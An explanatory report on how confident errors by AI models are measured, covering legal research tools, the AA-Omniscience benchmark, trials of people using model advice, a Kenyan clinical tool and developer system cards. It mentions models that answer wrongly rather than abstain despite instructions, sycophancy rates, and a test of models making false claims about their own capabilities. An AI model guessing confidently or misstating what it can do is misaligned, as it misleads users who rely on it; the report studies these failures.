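Court records don't show whether specialised legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. Magesh and colleagues tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), using tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal sources before answering. The tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 did on its own, but still got 17% to 33% of answers wrong, depending on the tool. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, including a real case described falsely. They ran the tests in 2024, so the figures don't show how reliable the companies' current tools are.

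Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a newer legal test called Harvey LAB-AA v1.1. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 120 tasks in which a model receives a set of files and has to produce legal documents. Three judges check the work against a list of criteria. If two of the three find that it meets every criterion, the task scores two-thirds. A single material hallucination, meaning important content that the source files don't support, reduces the task's score to zero.

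This rule is sensible for legal work, since one invented clause can ruin a contract. But we can't tell from a low score how often a model invents things, because a model can also lose marks for leaving something out. The test is also not fully independent, because Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, supplied the tasks and helped build this version.

The Artificial Analysis test also doesn't update the findings of Magesh and colleagues. They asked legal research products questions about the law, while Artificial Analysis asks models to draft documents from a file. A model could draft well and still misdescribe a precedent when a lawyer asks for one. Finding out whether legal research tools have improved since 2024 would require asking the current products comparable questions and applying the same definition of an error.

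### Counting wrong answers when a model doesn't know

Another of the company's tests comes closer to measuring confident errors, because it records whether a model answered or abstained. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including health, law and business. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, and removed ambiguous ones. The models have no access to search. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

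Another model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

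hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those where it gives a wrong answer, gives a partly correct answer or admits that it doesn't know. It excludes questions the model answers correctly.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported an accuracy of 57%, the highest so far, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly. On the other six, it either abstained or gave a partly correct answer. It therefore abstained on at most about 6% of questions, even though its instructions favoured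 abstaining.

A model with a lower hallucination rate can still make more errors. A model that got 20 of 100 questions right, got 40 wrong and abstained on 40 would have a hallucination rate of only 50%, but it would have given three more wrong answers than GPT-5.5. A fair comparison therefore usually requires both the rate and the accuracy, though sometimes the rate alone is enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%, so even if it had answered no questions correctly, it would have got only about 36% of them wrong. It did answer some correctly, so it must have made fewer errors than GPT-5.5.

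The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which matches a threshold of 50% in the scheme that Kalai and his co-authors proposed. Here, though, the model isn't told the size of the penalty, only that abstaining is better than being wrong. In the first results, from 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

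### The latest scores

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set with a new version of 3,000 questions. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The GPT-5.5 results below come from the old version and shouldn't be compared directly with those for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which come from the company's page as it stood on 1 November 2026. The page gives Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score, and Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate. The remaining figures are calculated using the formulas above.

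| Model and setting | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

(Percentages are rounded, so a row may not add up to exactly 100%.)

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but it answers more than one question in five incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but makes less than a quarter as many errors. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable because it gets more questions right, while Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check.

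Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score isn't among the three highest, so with so few errors it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Its low rate shows that a developer can now build a leading system that rarely gives a wrong answer to questions like these, though it doesn't make Argon the most knowledgeable model. In 2025 the rates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 were 64% and 81%.

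These percentages are not the chance that a chatbot will get a user's next question wrong. The program that wrote the questions favoured difficult ones, and most people use chatbots that can search the web. The answers are also only a few words long, so the test can't show whether a model would leave a crucial warning out of a page of advice. It records whether a model attempted or declined to answer, but not whether an attempt sounded certain or tentative.

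Artificial Analysis now includes these results in its main ranking of AI models, which is close to what Kalai and his co-authors had asked for. Accuracy makes up 10% of the overall score, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. These weights still discourage blind guessing. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, answering one more question instead of abstaining would raise the overall score, on average, only if the answer had at least a 58% chance of being right.

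## Experiments and field trials with people who use the advice

When researchers test a model alone, they usually give it all the relevant facts and grade its answer themselves. Real users decide what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. To learn whether people catch confident errors, and whether the advice leaves them better or worse off, researchers have to watch people use the model and compare them with a comparison group.

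### How users lost the right answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants imagined having the symptoms described in one or two of ten written scenarios. They chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or, in the comparison group, whatever they would normally use. Most people in the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

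When tested alone on the full text of a scenario, the three models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the comparison group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

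Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with more than 90% when given the full scenario.

Users also left out some of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Users then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance. The trial can't show how many users accepted a wrong suggestion because it sounded confident, though one participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

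In the most extreme example, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's reply, so neither had reason to suspect that the model's advice was inconsistent.

The scoring accounts for some of the gap between models and users. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so answers that named more conditions had an advantage. The comparison between groups of people is more reliable, because everyone answered the same question. The participants weren't ill, and the models are now old. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would.

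Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, a method developers might hope would find such problems cheaply. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario had no relationship with the real participants' scores.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

The Oxford researchers didn't control when the models made mistakes, which makes it hard to measure how wrong advice affects people. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial that solved this by planting the errors. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations,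 and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given the language model's original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

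These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

Both groups had a model, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better with no advice from a model. In an older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared doctors who used their usual resources with doctors randomly assigned to have GPT-4 as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that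 could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. No language model was involved, and the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In ordinary use, people may come to trust an adviser that is usually right in the same way.

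In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people behave when they miss an error. They planted plausible falsehoods in GPT-4's replies and recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Participants who caught more of the falsehoods tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Participants who missed more of them often copied whole sections and kept returning to the model's answer. Some of this second group hesitated and asked the model follow-up questions, but still accepted the falsehood.

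Liu and colleagues compared people who behaved differently by choice, so their results don't prove that reading the task first would make someone else more careful. They also set time limits that made the model's help necessary, which may have encouraged copying.

### Longer explanations, expressed doubt and citations

Developers can't train every user, but they can change how a model presents its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, varied the explanations that came with them, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared people's confidence in the answers with the models' internal confidence, and measured how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models dated from 2024 or earlier.

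Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of such research, reports that the study had 301 participants and that the longer explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the models', and they became better at telling which answers were right.

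A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" probably helps if a model uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users reject half of the answers that express doubt. If every answer expresses doubt, users avoid 10 errors but reject 40 right answers. If only 20 answers express doubt, and 14 of those are wrong, users avoid 7 errors and reject 3 right answers.

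Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. The effect persisted after they stopped using the system. Someone who has just received several very confident answers may therefore be less inclined to check their own next decision.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings that varied from case to case, using a newer model. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was based on ratings from three models from different families. The doctors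 who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

That total covers both sound and faulty recommendations, so the doctors must have gained more from the cues than they lost by ignoring any good advice. The balance could change in ordinary use, where fewer recommendations are wrong. If one in 25 is wrong, a system that catches every error but also flags a tenth of the sound recommendations will raise more than two false alarms for each error.

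Citations seem a more natural solution, because they let the reader check the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on Meta's Llama 4 Scout that searches medical texts and cites them. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after reading the assistant's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice, since the study had no comparison group that did so without the assistant.

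The doctors also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer. When they had been wrong and the assistant was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the assistant's answer, and in 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

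Doubting unsupported answers protected these doctors from almost every error, but they also ignored 33 of 50 correct answers that would have fixed their own mistakes. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign good and bad citations, so differences between the questions may explain part of the pattern. Even so, a citation that looks relevant doesn't guarantee that a doctor will notice a wrong answer.

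Developers could also show users where a model contradicts itself. If the two patients with haemorrhage symptoms had each seen both replies, they would have had an obvious reason to seek help. But models also contradict themselves on questions they sometimes get right, so users who distrusted every inconsistent answer would probably lose some correct ones, as the models did in Kalai and his co-authors' test.

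### A tool that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to check the work of the clinical officers who see its patients. These officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. When an officer finishes typing in an important part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software automatically sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow displays a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

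Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each clinic. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 didn't. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

For the main results, 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda's patient safety reports contained no identified cases of harm caused by the tool's advice.

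OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report the results, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten worked at Penda, which built the tool. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which reduced the risk of bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

The raters also saw only written notes. If an officer listens to a child's chest but doesn't record it, a rater may conclude that the examination never happened. A reminder to write it down would improve the rating without changing the child's care. In follow-up calls about patients' health, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

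The software alone may not explain the whole benefit. During the first month, clinicians with the tool resolved only slightly more of the problems behind red warnings than colleagues whose notes the model checked without showing them the results. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, recruited respected colleagues to promote it, and told each clinician how they ranked. The benefit grew after this campaign, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the campaign.

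Every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved their care. This is weak evidence because people can misjudge how much a model has helped them. Koch describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems with a language model. In the first experiment, their scores rose by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

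*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Michigan Public (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o. Three of the paper's authors were Penda employees, and none were from OpenAI.

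Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These raw percentages can be misleading because the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to each group. After adjusting for clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

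Experts again rated the notes of officers who had the tool more highly, and were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But officers with and without the tool did not clearly differ in how well they prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure. We would expect this if the tool improved record-keeping more than care. It is also possible that care improved but treatment failed too rarely in either group for the trial to detect the improvement.

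Individual patients may still have benefited. An officer told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 outputs that had triggered red warnings. The experts judged 91.8% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of those unjustified decisions must have been to ignore good advice or follow it only in part.

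### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from how often the advice was wrong. Qazi and colleagues made half the recommendations wrong for one group, while the Kenyan experts objected to about one in 24 of the outputs they reviewed. If a tool makes few errors, it can do more good than harm on average even if its users are poor at catching them.

The model also had better information in Nairobi, where a clinical officer had already questioned and examined the patient and the software sent the notes automatically. The Oxford participants had to work out which symptoms mattered before they could ask a useful question.

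The officers formed a view before the model commented on it, which gave them something to compare its answer with, but this order may not have contributed to their results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders. Doctors made better diagnoses with the model than with conventional resources alone, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Order may matter more when the advice is wrong, but that comparison doesn't settle the question.

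Being able to check the advice matters at least as much. An officer who receives a warning about a child's breathing can listen to the chest again, and a lawyer can look up a case. The doctors in Pakistan worked from written cases, so they could consult other resources but couldn't examine the patients, and they had about 12 minutes per case. A member of the public with a sudden headache may only be able to check an answer by doing another search.

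A mistaken warning does a different kind of damage from a mistaken answer. If AI Consult wrongly questions a sound prescription, the officer can dismiss the warning and keep the prescription, but someone with no plan of their own may take the wrong drug if a chatbot recommends it.

Warnings take attention, however, and people ignore them if there are too many. Early versions of AI Consult showed red warnings whenever parts of a patient's history were missing, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. This reduced interruptions but let some gaps pass without a red warning. A green tick can be a confident error if the model has overlooked something serious. The experts in the later trial reviewed only red warnings, so their figures don't measure how often this happened.

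### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often respond to concerns about confident errors by promising that a person will check the output. The Crown Prosecution Service already required such checks when its prosecutors cited rulings that didn't exist. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 doctors reviewed an assistant's answers, and the published counts can be used to calculate how much their review achieved.

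| Assistant's answer | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the assistant was wrong, and in all 31 they had known it before they saw the assistant's advice. In another 44 cases the doctor was also wrong at first, and none of these doctors found the right answer after reading the assistant's answer and its sources.

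The doctors corrected 31 of the assistant's errors, but they also gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the assistant was right. The assistant alone was right on 87.5% of the questions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors using it. This doesn't mean a clinic should let the assistant decide alone, because the questions came from published tests with fixed options. The count also treats every mistake as equally serious, even though a single error that a doctor catches could have killed a patient.

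*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which specialists had access to a chatbot's assessments in real consultations. An automated analysis could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, although such an analysis could miss a few wrong diagnoses among many sound ones.

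Careful review also takes time. *AI Consilium* describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer to make them. An employer that introduces a model to save time may not give its staff enough time to check the answers.

A deployer can test how well its staff review outputs by adding known errors to a sample, in a setting where the errors can't reach a client or patient, and counting how many the staff catch. It should also count the sound answers they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

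## What developers measure before and at release

A hospital or law firm can test how well its staff catch planted errors, but the company that trained the model can test much more. Developers ask a new model large sets of questions before release, reuse real conversations that outsiders can't see, and can read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. They publish some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. They also sell the model and decide which tests to run and which results to publish.

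Most of the published figures on wrong answers come from three test designs. In the simplest, the model answers short factual questions without web access, and a grader marks each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The second uses prompts like those people type, and another model splits each answer into claims and checks each one online. In the third, developers take tasks from a professional field such as medicine and mark each answer against a list of criteria.

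These designs can produce very different hallucination rates for the same model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, got 40% of difficult short questions wrong without web access. When it could search the web, 4.5% of the claims in its answers to typical ChatGPT prompts were false.

### Short questions without web access

OpenAI used SimpleQA for the short questions. Gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, and abstained on the other 5%. Its predecessor, o3, got 54% right and 46% wrong, so it almost never abstained. Under Artificial Analysis's definition of a hallucination rate, gpt-5-thinking's 40% would become 89%.

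Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July, reports results on the public part of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test. Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49, where 1 means every answer was right. Its accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 6% higher.

If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 gave 11 more right answers, 6 more wrong answers and 17 fewer abstentions per 100 questions. That is a net gain of five points for a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, but a net loss of seven for a user who loses three times as much, the penalty Kalai and his co-authors attach to a 75% threshold.

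Anthropic found a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which is Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. This time the extra errors slightly outweighed the extra right answers, so its net score was a little lower.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on, because few people ask a chatbot for one fact at a time. A grading model with web access identified the factual claims in each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. The first three columns of figures below come from a chart OpenAI published with the card, and the last column is calculated from them.

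| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The 29% comes from gpt-5-thinking's 7.2 correct claims per response. If those are 95.5% of its claims, it makes about 7.5 claims in total. If each independently has a 95.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.955^7.5, or 71%. The other 29% of responses would contain at least one error.

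OpenAI's figure of 4.8% is much lower partly because it counts only responses with a major error, while the claim figure includes minor errors. Errors probably also cluster. If a model confuses two drugs in its first sentence, several later claims may be wrong for the same reason. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes. They imply about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses, so anywhere from 4.8% to 34% of responses could contain an error. Some of the 95% of responses without a major error may therefore contain minor ones.

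The size of the improvement also depends on whether developers count claims or responses. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of wrong claims and 78% fewer responses with a major error, and a company could accurately advertise either figure.

Counting correct claims is useful because a model can reduce its errors by saying less. GPT-5-main gave far fewer responses with a major error than GPT-4o, but it also made about one fewer correct claim per response, so some of its improvement may have come from shorter answers.

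Checking a model's claims doesn't catch dangerous omissions. The method also counts a false claim as an error even when the model said it wasn't sure, so it doesn't measure how confidently the model stated it.

### How reliable the automatic grader is

OpenAI checked its grader by asking people to judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since a tired reviewer may accept a believable claim without looking it up, but OpenAI was evaluating its own tool.

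We can't use the 75% figure to correct the published error rates, because it depends on how many of the sampled claims were hard to judge, and OpenAI doesn't report that. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistake with every model, the comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate. In that case, a fall from 12.7% to 4.5% is good evidence of improvement, even if the true figures are a few points higher or lower.

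The same card describes a version of the test that outsiders could largely repeat. OpenAI took prompts from two public sets, LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, then search the web and mark them true, false or unsure in batches of ten. The grading instructions are in an appendix. Gpt-5-thinking made fewer than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web access when answering.

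In this test, o3 graded both its own answers and those of its successor, GPT-5. If o3 repeats its factual errors when grading, it will sometimes mark its own wrong answers as correct, which would make GPT-5's improvement look smaller than it was. Looking claims up online should reduce that problem but can't remove it, because o3 still has to assess which web pages are reliable.

### When a developer publishes only the reduction

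By 2026 OpenAI was publishing some of its results as percentage reductions, without the underlying error rates. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

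These are large reductions in the kinds of error that can do the most damage, but the announcement doesn't give the starting error rate, the number of prompts or the margin of error. The new model would get 9.5% of its claims wrong if the old one got 20% wrong, but just under 1% if the old one got 2% wrong. A clinic might reasonably use a model with the lower error rate for some tasks and refuse to use one with the higher rate.

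"Fewer hallucinated claims" may also refer to the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that are false. In the same announcement, OpenAI says the new model's answers are tighter and more to the point. If they contain a fifth fewer claims, a 52.5% fall in the number of false claims is only a 41% fall in the share that are false. Readers would still see fewer errors per answer, but each claim would be less reliable than if the share had fallen by 52.5%.

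An example in the announcement shows what a count can leave out. A user uploads a photo of some algebra and asks whether it looks right. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both begin by wrongly saying that it is correct, then find that the answer fails when they check it. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the user's mistake and solves the equation. OpenAI presents the newer model's reply as the stronger one, and it is, but a student who read only the first line of either reply would have received the same confident error.

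### User-flagged conversations as a test set

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the flagship model in September, reports that the company removes identifying details from these conversations and gives them to the new model. OpenAI then measures whether the reply contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged.

Astra made far fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat a flagged error. The improvement was greatest at the settings that give the model the least time to reason. OpenAI plotted these results in a chart but gave no percentages in the text. It warned that error rates on this set should be far higher than in ordinary use because it chose difficult conversations.

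Testing models on conversations in which users caught an error can distort comparisons between models as well as the absolute error rates. Suppose two models each get 10% of ordinary questions wrong, but not the same questions. The developer collects 100 conversations in which users caught the older model in an error, and tests both models on them. The older model might get 60 wrong, because it tends to repeat its mistakes, while the newer one might get only 10 wrong. The newer model would appear to make one-sixth as many errors, although both have the same error rate on ordinary questions.

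OpenAI's flagged conversations came from users of its earlier models, so Astra may have had this kind of advantage. The advantage is greater if many of the conversations came from the model it was compared with. It distorts the count of replies that repeat the flagged error more than the count of replies with any error, because a new model can avoid the old mistake but make a new one, which only the second count includes. A developer could remove most of the distortion by also testing both models on a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged.

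To measure sycophancy, OpenAI similarly scored a random sample of GPT-5's replies from an early live trial. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Judging whether a reply flatters someone is easier than judging whether it is true, because the grader doesn't need to look anything up. But OpenAI already had a grader that could check facts online, so it had the means to measure a live error rate too.

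### HealthBench Professional

For medical advice, OpenAI uses HealthBench Professional, a public test built around the ways clinicians use a model. A grading model scores each answer against a list of criteria. This scoring can penalise omissions, which a check of individual claims would miss. That matters because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for each additional 500 characters and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The older GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters and fell from 57.2 to 51.8, a drop about two points larger than Astra's.

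A model can lose points for a dangerous recommendation or for leaving out a useful but inessential detail, and the total doesn't distinguish between them, so Astra's 64.7 doesn't mean that about 35% of its answers were wrong. The score also depends on which questions are included. On the original HealthBench, which covers health questions more generally, Astra scored 36.6 on the Hard subset and 95.5 on the Consensus subset.

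The same model can get different scores even on a public test. OpenAI reported a score of 63.4 for Astra on HealthBench Professional in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. On 22 September it corrected the figures in the system card, explaining that it had misconfigured the earlier test. The correction raised Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

OpenAI also ran the test on its competitors' models, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.4 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead, so the 58.1 is a combined score for two models. A grader may also give higher scores to the style of answer that its developer trains for. Because the test is public, Anthropic or a university could rerun it with a different grader to see whether the ranking changes.

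### A hallucination rate with no definition

The launch announcement for Astra gives scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in the model's hallucination rate, which a reader would naturally take to mean its rate of false statements about the world.

The benchmark probably measures only how often the model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI lists it under alignment, alongside tests of whether the model stays within its permitted limits. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination" test for such claims, and says that in one test Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate claims about its capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so these are probably the same results, although OpenAI doesn't say so. If they are, the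 4.2% covers errors such as Astra claiming it can open a file when it can't, and readers can infer little from it about how often Astra gets a drug dose or a court ruling wrong.

The figure also changed on the day of the launch. In Fortune, Forlini (2026), *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from a few hours later gave 2% and 9.4%, which made Astra appear to hallucinate about a fifth as often as Sol instead of about a third as often. The original figures were back by the next evening.

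OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and how the test is run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate. That is a fair description of such tests, but when a rate is only 4.2%, a variation of a few percentage points is about as large as the rate itself.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the benchmark and omitted the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin of error. If the benchmark had 100 items, Astra failed about four, and its true failure rate could plausibly be from 2% to 10%. With 5,000 items, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point either way.

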